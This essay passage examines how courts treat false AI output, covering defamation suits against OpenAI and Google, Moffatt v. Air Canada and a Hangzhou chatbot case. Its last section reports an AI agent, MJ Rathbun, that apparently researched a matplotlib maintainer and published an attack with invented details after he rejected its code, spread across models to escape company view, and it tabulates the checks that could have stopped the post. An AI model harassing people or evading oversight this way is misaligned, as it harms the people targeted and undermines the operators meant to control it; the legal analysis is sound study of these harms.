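Psychologists measure how a falsehood affects its readers, but defamation law mainly protects the person it is about, who can sue whoever published it. Judges then have to decide whether the harm occurs when a stranger reads the text, or only when the stranger believes it or acts on it. Courts in Georgia, Delaware and Munich have ruled on false statements generated by language models, and they reached different answers about when the harm occurs.

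### One reader is enough

A lie about someone can't damage their reputation if only they have read it, so defamation law requires publication to at least one other person. A letter to one employer is enough. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) writes that a plaintiff in Delaware must show that the statement was defamatory, it reached a third party, it was about the plaintiff, the third party understood that it was damaging, and the plaintiff suffered an injury.

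Defamation law therefore does not cover text that a model has generated but nobody has received, or an invented criminal record that a chatbot shows only to the person it describes. A claim can arise once the text reaches someone else.

Injury to a reputation is hard to prove, because people who think less of someone seldom say so. Ashley MacIsaac found out what the organisers believed about him only because they cancelled his concert. For certain accusations, such as a serious crime, some courts therefore presume that the statement did harm. American lawyers call this defamation per se. Other courts want more evidence:

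| Place | What the claimant must show about harm |
|---|---|
| Delaware | No financial loss, for certain kinds of accusation |
| Tennessee | An actual injury, which can be emotional distress |
| England and Wales | Serious harm to reputation, past or likely; for a business, serious financial loss |
| Germany, for an order to stop | No financial loss, but an unlawful statement and a risk that it will recur |

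The English rule, from the Defamation Act 2013, is the strictest of these. In Lachaux (2019), the UK Supreme Court held that claimants must show serious harm by pointing to the statement's actual impact as well as the meaning of its words. A judge may infer that impact from how serious the accusation was and how many people read it.

### A reader who did not believe it

Mark Walters presents two nationally syndicated radio programmes in the United States and campaigns for gun rights. In 2023 a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. Riehl sat on the foundation's board, and Walters was one of its spokesmen. ChatGPT falsely stated that the suit accused Walters of fraud and embezzlement. Riehl found the claim suspicious, and he knew that this version of ChatGPT only had information from before the lawsuit. Within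 90 minutes he was sure that ChatGPT had made the accusation up.

Walters sued OpenAI over the output this one reader saw. In May 2025 a Georgia court granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial after both sides have gathered evidence. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, law professor Goldman describes three separate grounds for the ruling.

The court found that the output had no defamatory meaning. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) reports that the court asked what a reasonable reader in the position of Riehl, the journalist, would have concluded. Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before, OpenAI had repeatedly warned him that it could, and he knew about ChatGPT's cutoff date. A reasonable reader with that knowledge would not have taken the accusation as fact without checking it, and neither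 did Riehl.

The court also found that OpenAI was not at fault. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it sometimes invents facts. The court replied that this reasoning would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however much care it took, and that Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently. As a public figure, he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had made great efforts to reduce such errors, and Walters did not rebut this.

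Finally, Walters had no damages to recover. He conceded under questioning that he had suffered no actual loss, so the court could not presume one. He also could not claim punitive damages, which punish a publisher rather than compensate for a loss. Georgia law requires a plaintiff to request a retraction before seeking them, and Walters had never asked OpenAI for one.

The requirement makes sense for a newspaper, which can print a correction that many of the original readers will see. OpenAI had only one reader to reach, and he already knew the truth. Stopping ChatGPT from generating the accusation for other people would have been more useful. Caponetto would not call that a retraction, since it isn't addressed to anyone who read the original claim.

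In this case, the company lost control of the text when ChatGPT displayed it, and Riehl undid its effect by checking it. He can't unread the sentence, but it seems to have done no lasting harm. Walters himself said it had not harmed him, and he would almost certainly have failed the English test as well. The case tells us little about whether corrections work, though, because Riehl never believed the falsehood.

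Goldman thinks the case was so weak that other courts can learn only a limited amount from it. He also sees a problem with judging OpenAI by industry standards, since a company of its size largely sets them. Smaller developers might find them harder to meet.

### Readers whom nobody has identified

Riehl was a known reader who could testify, but people usually don't know who has read AI output about them. Google made this its main objection to a suit by Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist from Tennessee. In his *Complaint* (2025), Starbuck accuses Google of spreading falsehoods about him through its AI products for nearly two years. He bases his claim on 22 outputs dated between August 14 and October 17, 2025. They included accusations of rape and of abusing an ex-wife who does not exist, as well as claims that he had been convicted of assault and had pleaded guilty after shooting a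 man in the leg. Google does not argue that any of this is true.

Google asked the court to dismiss the case before either side had gathered evidence, and Adams refused on July 24, 2026. At this stage a Delaware court accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations and considers only whether he could possibly succeed, so the ruling did not decide whether Google defamed Starbuck. Google conceded, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory.

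To show publication, Starbuck alleged that the outputs had reached his children and colleagues. He also described, but did not name, two people who had approached him in 2025. A woman asked whether the assault allegations were true, and another person said they believed he had taken part in the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. His lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that the witnesses would eventually have to be named and testify.

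Starbuck alleged that false statements about him had gone to 2,843,917 users, a number that came from Google's own AI. Google objected that he could hardly accuse a system of constant falsehood and then rely on its output. Adams replied that to reject the number now, the court would have to assume that the AI's output was always false. It was at least possible that the system tracked its users and that the count was correct.

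This is reasonable as a procedural answer, but the number is poor evidence. A model could report such a count accurately only if it had access to usage records, and a model that has invented convictions could have invented the count too. If the number did turn out to be right, that would be awkward for Google, because the records that proved publication might also identify the people who needed a correction, and Google could then try to send them one.

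Even accurate records of who asked about Starbuck might not show which accusation each person read. Courts can presume that somebody read a newspaper article, and every copy has the same words. A language model may generate different text for each user, so a screenshot from one conversation doesn't prove what appeared in another. The judge inferred that some of the 2.8 million users must have received some of the 22 outputs, and called Google's demand for details unworkable in a case of mass publication. Treating the outputs as mass publication helps Starbuck at this stage, but he will need better evidence at trial.

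Google also relied on Walters, arguing that nobody had believed the outputs or could reasonably have believed them. Adams held that Delaware law doesn't require a third party to believe the statement, only that they would understand it as defamatory. This makes some sense, because someone who only half believes that a man is a rapist may still repeat the story or keep their children away from him.

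The judge gave two other reasons for not following the Walters decision. First, the Georgia court had a full record of what Riehl knew and which warnings he saw, but no such record existed for the people who read the AI's statements about Starbuck. Second, the two plaintiffs made different arguments about malice. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that Riehl's answer would be false. Starbuck alleged that he had warned Google beforehand and that it had deliberately designed its AI to harm him. His source for the allegation about deliberate design, as for the user count, was the AI itself, so the two claims are about equally reliable.

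On the remaining question, damage, Google wanted the court to apply Tennessee law, under which judges cannot presume it. Adams did not have to choose between the two states' laws, because Starbuck had described emotional distress, which Tennessee accepts as damage. Starbuck said he feared that someone who believed the accusations would attack him or his family. He also said police had recently arrested a person for threatening to kill him, though in the passages the judge relied on, he did not allege that the outputs had caused the threat.

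### The same falsehood, generated again

The dates may be Starbuck's best evidence. He first complained in December 2023, when Google's chatbot was still called Bard, in a public post that tagged Google and its chief executive. An employee contacted him the same day but wrote two months later that she had been unable to help and had resigned. On July 31 and August 12, 2025, he sent letters that reached Google's legal department. All 22 outputs came after the second letter.

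Five of them are dated August 14, two days after the letter, so Google may not have had time to do much about those. The last is dated more than two months after the letter. The claim about the Capitol riot appears four times between August 15 and August 27.

Courts have held that refusing to retract a false statement can be evidence of malice. A request for correction can therefore help a plaintiff in Delaware by showing what the publisher knew, which is different from why Walters needed one in Georgia. But the judge had not seen Starbuck's letters and did not know which falsehoods they mentioned. Starbuck will also have to prove that the particular people responsible for the outputs acted with malice, not just that somebody at Google had received a complaint.

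James Keene, an author who describes himself as a former FBI operative, alleges a longer gap, though his claims remain unproven. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his claim that Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, described him in May 2025 as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. He complained that month, and he says Google privately apologised for an unknown error. On June 15, 2026, another overview allegedly described him as serving life without parole. A federal judge in Illinois let part of his suit go ahead in September 2026, and Keene added the newer statements in October.

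A publisher in Munich obtained a court order against this kind of repetition. When people typed the name of its business, Verlagshaus24, into Google, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". The regional court, LG München I (2026), describes the overviews that followed on January 20 and 26, 2026. One began with "Yes" and called the business known for dubious practices. Together they linked the publisher to subscription traps, frequent changes of name and unexpected invoices for services such as "premium" packages, sent after supposed phone calls that many customers could not remember. The first source Google displayed for this was a law firm's warning that concerned a different business and didn't mention the publisher.

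The publisher and a related company emailed a complaint through their lawyers on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints at that address, so they resubmitted it through an online form. They say the same search produced an overview with much the same content on February 10. Two weeks later, Google asked them for more information.

The overview later changed to include an explicit warning not to confuse Verlagshaus24 with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts. This was a fairly good correction by the standards of the warehouse fire experiments, because it explained where the mistake came from. But only people who searched again would see it.

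Google argued that the court no longer needed to act, since the disputed text had disappeared. The judges disagreed because Google's overviews varied, and Google itself said it could not rule out its algorithms producing the same claims again. Google had also not given the publishers a binding promise to pay a penalty if that happened, which in the court's view could have removed the risk.

The judges' reasoning matters for text that a model generates on request, because such text can recur after it is deleted. A newspaper's false article stays off its website once deleted, but deleting an overview leaves in place the model and the web pages that produced it. The same problem arose with the chatbot that admitted its mistake about a footbridge to one walker and then repeated it to the next. Kukla's standard for retraction, which requires a speaker to stop making the claim to everybody, is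 close to what the Munich court demanded of Google.

The injunction, dated May 28, 2026, forbids eight claims about the publisher and seven about the related company. For each breach, the court can impose a fine of up to €250,000 or detain Google's managers for up to six months. American courts rarely issue such orders because of a long-standing rule against restraining speech in advance. An order against listed claims would also be of limited use to someone like Starbuck, because the AI allegedly produced new false accusations about him from week to week.

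The court refused two of the publishers' requests. One was to forbid the claim that they worked with a certain debt collection company. The publishers had not shown that this was false, and it was not damaging enough for Google to have to prove it true. The other was to forbid the statement that they sold subscriptions dishonestly and then used debt collection. The judges said that neither overview contained this statement and that it was at most a conclusion readers might draw, which a court cannot forbid. This is puzzling, because the first overview, as reproduced in the judgment, ends with almost exactly those words. The principle still matters more than the mistake, because an order that stops Google from displaying a text can't make readers give up an opinion they formed from it.

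This was an interim ruling, and the judges treated the claims as false because Google had not substantiated them. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google has contested the outcome. Xpert.Digital quotes a statement that the company disagreed with the ruling and planned to appeal.

### Labels, links and warnings

Google had labelled its summaries as AI overviews and linked them to their sources. A menu beside each summary opened a box with further explanation. Google argued in Munich that sensible users could therefore see that the content came from other websites, and that they knew not to trust AI blindly.

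The judges rejected this partly because the overviews contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. They also compared users to people who read only the front page of a newspaper. German courts hold publishers responsible for a headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it. Each overview was a complete answer and contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check. The judges added that the summaries would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for them if users had to open every link.

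Google has taken the argument from warnings further in the United States. Mealey's *Google* (2026) describes a January brief in Keene's case, in which the company argued that ordinary users would not believe that its overviews conveyed facts, given the disclaimers. In September the judge ruled that he could not dismiss the case on that basis because the parties disagreed about whether a disclaimer had appeared at all. Adams likewise declined to consider Google's disclaimers in Starbuck's case because the court didn't know which ones had been visible to readers of the accusations.

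These courts may disagree less than their results suggest. The Georgia court had evidence that one particular reader had seen the warnings and taken them seriously, while the Munich court found no such warning in the text. None of these decisions involves a prominent warning beside an accusation and ordinary readers with no special reason for doubt, which would be a better test of whether the courts disagree.

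Experiments on ChatGPT's disclaimer and on deepfake videos suggest that such an accusation would still influence many readers despite the warning. A disclaimer can show that a company took some care, which is relevant to fault, but it is weak evidence that readers did not believe what they read. Goldman points out that if disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, lawsuits of this kind are pointless.

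The dispute about links also raised the question of who had made the statements. Search engines have some protection in Germany because they mostly point to what other people have written. LG München I held that the overviews were Google's own statements, since the AI had weighed, arranged and combined material in its own words, and only Google could influence how it did so. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz, this and another recent decision share the basic principle that a provider is liable for an AI output as if it had written it, provided that people understand the output as the provider's own statement.

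On this view a company speaks through its chatbot, even though nobody at the company has read the sentence. Williams and Bayne doubted that this is true of general chatbots. The judges had a practical reason for the view, because the publishers would otherwise have had nobody to sue. The owners of the linked websites had never made the accusations, and a search engine that only displayed other people's content would have been required to act only on obvious violations. If the court is right, Löhr's worry about statements for which nobody is responsible does not arise.

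However, the judges did not treat the overviews like ordinary speech in every respect. When they weighed Google's freedom of expression against the publishers' rights, they gave that freedom less weight because the opinions came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction. The court therefore treated the overviews as Google's own statements when assigning liability, but not quite as Google's opinions when considering free speech. These positions are in some tension, although a company can reasonably be responsible for a product that doesn't express its views.

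### Cancelled contracts

No court has measured a loss from any of the statements discussed so far. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, says it can show a loss. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the company alleges that a Google AI tool invented a statement about it that the cited sources did not support. Customers then cancelled contracts, and the company is seeking more than $100 million. In January 2026 a federal court sent the case back to the state courts.

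If the allegation is true, this falsehood had more effect than the one about Walters, because readers believed it and acted on it. The company can show the value of a cancelled contract, and the customer can say why they cancelled. That evidence would also be useful in England, where a business has to show that a statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious financial loss. But it may be hard to separate these cancellations from those that would have happened anyway, and no court has found that the company lost the $100 million it is asking for.

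A correction from Google or a phone call from the company might have saved a contract at any time before the customer cancelled it. Some customers might still return if they learned the truth, but others will have hired a competitor by then. Damages would compensate the company for that lost business but not restore it. A person who loses money by relying on a chatbot's answer has a different sort of claim, because the person harmed is the reader.

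### Where the courts place the harm

The Georgia court looked for harm in what the reader believed, and it found the accusation not defamatory because Riehl did not believe it. In Delaware, the wrong can occur as soon as another person receives the statement and could understand it as damaging. Adams let the case continue with Starbuck's own fear as the injury, and that fear depends on what he thinks other people have read.

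LG München I found it sufficient that Google had displayed overviews containing statements that could seriously damage the publishers' standing in business and might appear again. To prove the display, the publishers produced emails with copies attached and a printout of a results page. The court did not ask what any customer had read or believed. Wolf River, by contrast, has to connect the text to customers' decisions, at least for the contracts it says it lost.

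These rules determine when somebody can sue, which may be before an effect becomes irreversible. Delaware's rule spares plaintiffs from having to prove what strangers believed, which would be a good reason for the rule even if most of those strangers would readily accept a correction. Germany's order to stop a statement is useful because some potential readers have not seen the statement yet.

Starbuck's distress, if he can prove it, would nevertheless be a harm that a text caused without any reader acting on it, which counts against the view that a text does no damage until someone acts. The damage may not be permanent, since he might stop being afraid if he had good reason to think that the people who read the accusations now knew they were false. The Munich publishers would benefit from the same assurance, but their injunction applies only to what Google displays from now on. It does not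 require Google to find the people who read the overviews in January.

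## Moffatt v. Air Canada: harm through reliance on a chatbot's answer

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website the same day for a flight from Vancouver. The airline charges less when someone travels because a close relative has died, and Moffatt asked the website's chatbot how this worked. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could still get the lower fare by sending in a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. That was false, because Air Canada did not accept such requests after the trip.

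Mark Walters and Robby Starbuck sued over what other people had read about them, whereas Moffatt sued as the reader, over lost money. Lawyers call this kind of claim negligent misrepresentation. It requires reliance, meaning that the reader acted on the statement because they believed it, and that they lost something as a result.

### Two tickets and a screenshot

According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt booked a $794.98 one-way flight to Toronto for the following day. They also phoned the airline, and an agent put the reduced fare at about $380 each way. There is no evidence that the agent mentioned the rule about applying afterwards. Five days later, still relying on the chatbot's answer, Moffatt bought a ticket home for $845.38.

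Moffatt applied for the reduced fare on November 17 and then exchanged emails with the airline for months. In February 2023, Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. A representative admitted that the answer contained "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. An update could protect later customers, but it did nothing for Moffatt. Moffatt took the dispute to the tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia.

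Air Canada argued that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure and could have found the correct rule on a page linked in the chatbot's answer. It also denied liability for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. He called that "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. Rivers did not need to decide whether a chatbot can assert anything, which philosophers dispute, because he held the company responsible for the words either way.

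The airline also pointed to the terms of its contract with passengers, but it never gave the tribunal a copy. Rivers awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

### The five requirements

Rivers took his test from the Supreme Court of Canada's *Queen (D.J.) v. Cognos Inc* (1993). Queen, an accountant, left a secure job in Calgary to work on a computer project in Ottawa. Nobody at his interview told him that head office had not yet approved the project's funding. Within five months of his move, the company cut back the project, and it later dismissed him. The court held the company liable and listed five things such a claimant has to show.

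The speaker must owe the listener a duty of care, which arises from a special relationship between them. Rivers took only a sentence to find that relationship in the ordinary dealings between an airline and its customer. Wong, a lawyer who argues that the rules for human speakers should apply equally to machines, writes that Moffatt seems to be the only authority directly on point.

The statement must also be untrue, inaccurate or misleading. Nobody seriously disputed this, because the chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's own page.

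The speaker must also have been careless. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, although the airline had provided no information about how the chatbot worked. The Georgia court that ruled against Walters wanted evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently, but Rivers did not ask for any. McMillan's *A Word of Caution* points out that the decision doesn't make clear whether the chatbot used AI. Whether it did makes no difference to who was liable, since Rivers would have treated an ordinary webpage the same way, but it does affect how easily the airline could stop the mistake from recurring. Staff can edit a scripted answer once for everybody, whereas a language model may repeat the same falsehood in new words, as the judges in Munich feared.

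The listener must have reasonably relied on the statement. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute if they had known they would have to pay the full fare. He saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. The correct rule was one click away, but it did little to correct the chatbot's answer because Moffatt had no reason to look for it.

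Finally, the reliance must have caused a loss. Moffatt had paid more than the reduced fare for both tickets.

### When the claim was complete

Three of the five requirements were met as soon as the chatbot's answer appeared on Moffatt's screen: the airline owed Moffatt a duty, the answer was false, and the airline had been careless in displaying it. The other two depended on what Moffatt did next, so there would have been no claim if Moffatt had closed the page and stayed at home.

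The Ontario Court of Appeal's *Hamilton (City) v. Metcalfe & Mansfield Capital Corporation* (2012) suggests that Moffatt's loss came before Air Canada refused the refund. The city of Hamilton bought $10 million of short-term notes on July 24, 2007, and alleged that the sellers had misled it about them. The market collapsed three weeks after the purchase, and on September 26 the city did not get its money back. Ontario law allowed two years to sue, and the city sued one day short of two years after that September date.

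The court held that the city had sued too late. Its claim was complete when it bought the notes, and it had discovered the problem by late August. The judges distinguished *damage*, being worse off than before the transaction, from *damages*, the money that measures the loss. Only damage has to exist for the claim to be complete, even if the size of the loss is not yet known.

On this reasoning, Moffatt's claim for each flight was complete when they paid for it, on November 11 for the first and November 16 for the second. The Ontario decision does not bind a tribunal in British Columbia, and Rivers did not need to decide when the claims were complete. He ordered interest from November 17, when Moffatt first asked for the refund.

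A claim can be complete before the loss is irreversible. According to the airline's page, the reduced fare was unavailable once travel was complete, so Moffatt could apparently still have asked for it between booking and flying. If the agent on the phone had mentioned the rule, Moffatt might have got the lower fare on both flights, or decided not to go. Air Canada received the refund request on November 17, a day before the flight home, so a quick and accurate reply might still have saved the discount on that ticket, although the decision doesn't discuss this.

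For most of that week, either side could easily have prevented the loss. The airline could have corrected the chatbot's answer, and Moffatt could have opened the link if they had had any reason to doubt that answer.

### A false answer that changed nothing

In a case from China, the correction did arrive in time. In June 2025 a user asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university. According to Sixth Tone, an English-language news site, the chatbot made up a campus and kept insisting it existed after the user objected. It also offered to pay 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. When the user gave it admissions information from the university's website, the chatbot admitted its mistake and suggested suing at the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there for 9,999 yuan.

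The court dismissed the claim. The user said they had missed a chance to apply and had spent time and money checking the facts, but offered no evidence of either loss, according to *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026) in the Chinese legal newspaper 浙江法治报. The judges also found that the false answer had not materially affected the user's decision about where to apply. They found the company not at fault because it displayed prominent warnings and had the model look up documents before answering, a common way to reduce errors.

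The user was told something false, argued about it and went to find the truth. The only loss left to repair was the time this took. If a court awarded money for that time, a falsehood could cause a legal loss even if no one believed it. The Hangzhou court's decision makes such a claim difficult, at least without proof.

In misrepresentation, the harm occurs when someone relies on a false statement, though the careless act may be complete when the text appears. If Air Canada's chatbot had given the same answer to a thousand people, those who did not rely on it to book a flight would have had no claim. In defamation, Delaware's courts roughly treat publication itself as the harm, though the Georgia court gave weight to whether the reader believed the accusation. Commentators sometimes miss this difference and treat publication as the harm in both wrongs.

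The difference makes sense because the person at risk from a false answer is the one who reads it, and they can protect themselves by learning the truth, without anyone else having to be told. MacIsaac knew that the accusation against him was false, but that did not help him because the organisers had to know it too. A reader's own mistake is therefore among the easier effects of a text to undo, until they act on it.

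That moment can be hard to notice. Moffatt's reliance left two receipts, but people also rely on statements by not acting. An applicant who is wrongly told that a university has closed a course may let the deadline pass, and the last chance to correct the answer is then lost without anyone taking a visible step.

### Is a business bound by what its chatbot promises?

The user in Hangzhou also argued that the company owed the 100,000 yuan because its chatbot had promised it. The judges rejected this as well. An AI system has no legal personality in China, so it can't make a binding promise, and they held that it can't act as the company's agent or messenger either. The company had not used the model to announce its intentions and had never indicated that it would be bound by whatever the model generated. The user also could not reasonably have relied on a promise that came up at random in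 a conversation. In speech act theory, the words had no illocutionary effect, so no duty arose and the company had nothing to retract.

Air Canada's chatbot had also offered money, as a later refund. Rivers made the airline pay because it had been careless and Moffatt had relied on the answer, not because he treated the offer as a contract. Moffatt received about what the chatbot had offered, but the same reasoning would not have helped a customer who only took a screenshot of the offer and asked for the money.

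The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. Air Canada's chatbot was on the airline's website to answer questions about its own fares. The Chinese company's chatbot discussed a university that the company did not run, and warned users that it could be wrong. A senior judge at the Hangzhou court has since urged the public to check the output of such systems against several sources. That is sensible advice for a general chatbot, but it would be odd to expect an airline's customers to check the airline's own rules elsewhere.

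*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, published in July 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, draws a similar distinction. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, a business is more likely to be liable for false output if it presents a chatbot as communicating on its behalf, adopts the output or publishes it without adequate oversight. The carelessness may lie in how people designed, tested and deployed the system more than in any particular sentence. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* adds that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for downstream harms they could not foresee.

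The statement is not law. According to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), its central conclusion is that existing English law is flexible enough to deal with AI. The statement's approach to chatbots seems right because it puts the duty on the party best placed to prevent the mistake. If the fault lies in testing, the airline can best prevent harm before any customer asks a question.

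### Unwinding a contract

Damages compensate the misled person and leave the contract standing. Contract law also offers rescission, which is much closer to a reversal. A person who entered a contract because of a false statement can have the contract set aside, even if the speaker was not careless. Each side then gives back what it received, and courts treat the contract as if it had never existed. But as an article on chatbots in the New Law Journal explains, the statement must have induced a contract, so rescission does not help someone who relied on a false answer in some other way.

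Rescission undoes a commitment from the beginning, whereas the retractions that Caponetto describes end it only from the time they are made. The choice to rescind also belongs to the person who was misled, while only the speaker can retract a statement.

English and Canadian courts have long refused rescission when the misled person learned the truth and carried on with the contract anyway, or when too much time had passed. In Leaf v. International Galleries (1950), a man who had bought a painting described as a Constable found out five years later that it wasn't one, and the English Court of Appeal would not let him return it.

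Rescission also fails if the parties can no longer give back roughly what they received. Judges can adjust the money to account for wear or use, but they can't return goods that someone has consumed.

The remaining bar to rescission protects outsiders. Suppose a fraudster buys a car with a worthless cheque and sells it to someone who buys it in good faith. If the original owner has not rescinded by then, the new buyer keeps the car. In a 1960s case, an owner named Caldwell discovered the fraud the next day but couldn't find the man who had taken his Jaguar, so he told the police and a motoring association. The English Court of Appeal held that this was enough to rescind, so a finance company that bought the car in good faith a day or two later lost it.

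The sender of a false text can't retrieve shared copies either, though for a different reason. The car could physically go back to its first owner, but courts refuse to take it from someone who did nothing wrong.

On the evening of November 11, Moffatt could in principle have returned the unused ticket and got the $794.98 back, but this was no longer possible after the flight. Even before the flight, rescission would have been a poor remedy, because Moffatt wanted to make the trip at the lower price.

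### What the money restored

Damages for misrepresentation are supposed to put the claimant where they would have been if nobody had made the false statement. That position is a baseline, like those in side-effect penalties, and it is just as hard to choose. If the chatbot had given no answer, Moffatt might have found the right page and claimed the lower fare in time, or might have paid full price without expecting a refund. If it had answered correctly, Moffatt could have applied before travelling or stayed at home.

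Rivers took the reduced fare of $380 as the value of each flight, added taxes and charges, and awarded the difference between that total and what Moffatt had paid, without working through these possibilities. This award fits a baseline in which the chatbot explained the rule correctly and Moffatt applied in time. It fits less well with Rivers's finding that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price, which might instead suggest a baseline in which Moffatt did not travel.

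The decision also contains two arithmetic errors. Moffatt's tickets add up to $1,640.36, not $1,630.36, and the reduced price of the first flight should be $464.23, not $474.23. Both errors favoured the airline, so by the tribunal's method Moffatt should have received $670.88, $20 more than the award.

Even so, compensation came closer to restoring the earlier state here than it did for MacIsaac, because a payment can replace lost money almost exactly. But Moffatt received it only after 15 months and a legal claim, and it could not restore the chance to decide about the trip knowing what it would cost.

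## The MJ Rathbun blog post: an agent publishes an attack on a developer

Air Canada's chatbot could only answer customers who asked it something. In February 2026, an AI agent named MJ Rathbun used its own blog and its own account on the code-sharing site GitHub to publish an unsolicited 1,100-word attack on an engineer who had turned down its code. The agent also posted a log of the commands it ran, so we can tell fairly precisely at what point it published the draft.

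### From a rejected change to a public attack

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing graphs that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Maintainers review proposed code changes, called pull requests, and decide which to accept. According to Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, coding agents had been sending matplotlib a surge of poor contributions, so the project required every contribution to involve a human who understood the code.

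The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that anyone can install. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* describes OpenClaw as prompts that define how the agent behaves, a connector to services such as email, and a timer that lets the agent act on its own schedule. Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)* dates the agent's GitHub account to January 31 and the start of the incident to February 10.

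The agent's pull request replaced a slow function with a faster one in three places. Shambaugh closed it because matplotlib had reserved the task for human newcomers. The agent then looked up his past contributions. *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the log the agent posted on February 11, lists the commands for this search under the heading "Research the target". The agent found at least seven similar improvements by Shambaugh that matplotlib had accepted, and used them to argue that the project had taken his 25% speedup but refused the agent's 36% speedup.

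That comparison left out Shambaugh's own work on the improvement. In a follow-up post, *More Things Have Happened*, he explains that he had found it, described the solution and measured the gain himself. Making the change would have taken him less time than writing it up, but he left it for a beginner to learn from.

The agent's post, *Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story*, accused Shambaugh of prejudice and attributed it to insecurity about being replaced. Shambaugh says it also presented invented details as fact and used personal information from elsewhere on the internet. The agent published the post on its blog and linked to it in the pull request's discussion. The log lists "Made it a permanent public record" among the agent's achievements.

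### How much a person decided

The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* summarises the operator's account. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine and switched between models from several companies so that no company could see everything it did. The operator had told it to schedule jobs that would find projects, submit code and check for replies, and otherwise sent short messages such as "Any blog updates?" and "Respond how you want." The operator denies asking for the attack or reading it before it went online, and says they replied "You should act more professional" when the agent reported negative reactions.

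The operator also released SOUL.md, the agent's personality file. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not let humans intimidate it. Its "only real rule" was not to be an asshole or leak private information. It contained no instruction to attack anyone, and none to ask before publishing. The agent was also invited to edit the file, and the operator could not say which model had added or changed some lines, including one about not standing down.

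How far the agent acted alone remains uncertain. In another follow-up, *Forensics and More Fallout*, Shambaugh reports that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening, February 10, and that the attack appeared 8 hours in. This is good evidence that software was running the account, but weaker evidence that the agent attacked on its own, because a person could have sent a single instruction at any time during those hours. A later comment from the agent's account doesn't help much, since it included claims both that an operator had given the agent guidance and that the agent had deployed itself.

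Shambaugh thinks the agent probably researched, wrote and uploaded the post on its own. He puts the chance that a human was posing as the agent at 5%, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?*. AI Incident Database's *Report 6871* (2026) is more cautious, with a title that says the agent "allegedly" published the post. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* also calls it an alleged agent, and notes that people had been posing as AI on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The main evidence about what instructions the agent received is the operator's own account, and the operator had an obvious reason to play down any part in the attack.

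Because of this uncertainty, the case doesn't show whether requiring approval before publication would have helped. If the operator is telling the truth, an approval request would have given a person a chance to stop the post. If the operator ordered the attack, the request would have achieved nothing, because the operator would have approved the post.

### Between the draft and the public page

The log shows that the agent wrote the post, published it and drew attention to it in separate operations. It saved the text in its copy of the website's files and recorded the change there with a "commit". So far the text existed only on the operator's machine. The agent then used a "push" to send it to GitHub, which hosts the public site. It used another command to post the comment that tagged Shambaugh and linked to the attack.

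| Step | A check that could have stopped the attack | Who could have seen the text by then |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up Shambaugh | A monitor that notices research into a named person after a dispute | Nobody, since it did not exist yet |
| Writing the post | A refusal by the model, or a filter on its output | Nobody outside the system |
| Commit | A program that reads new posts before recording them | Nobody outside the system |
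| Push | Approval by the operator | Nobody outside the system |
| Comment with the link | Approval by the operator | Anyone who happened to visit the blog |

If any of the first four checks had worked, the text would have harmed nobody, which counts against treating text as irreversible from the moment a model generates it. The push was the step that mattered, and it belongs in the least recoverable class under Waghmare and Sufi's rule because its purpose was to deliver the text to outsiders.

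Even after the push, the attack might have gone almost unnoticed for a while because the blog was new. The agent's first comment in the discussion contained a broken link, so the agent deleted it and posted another with a working address. The agent could remove its comments, at least from the page, and it used that ability to make the attack easier to find.

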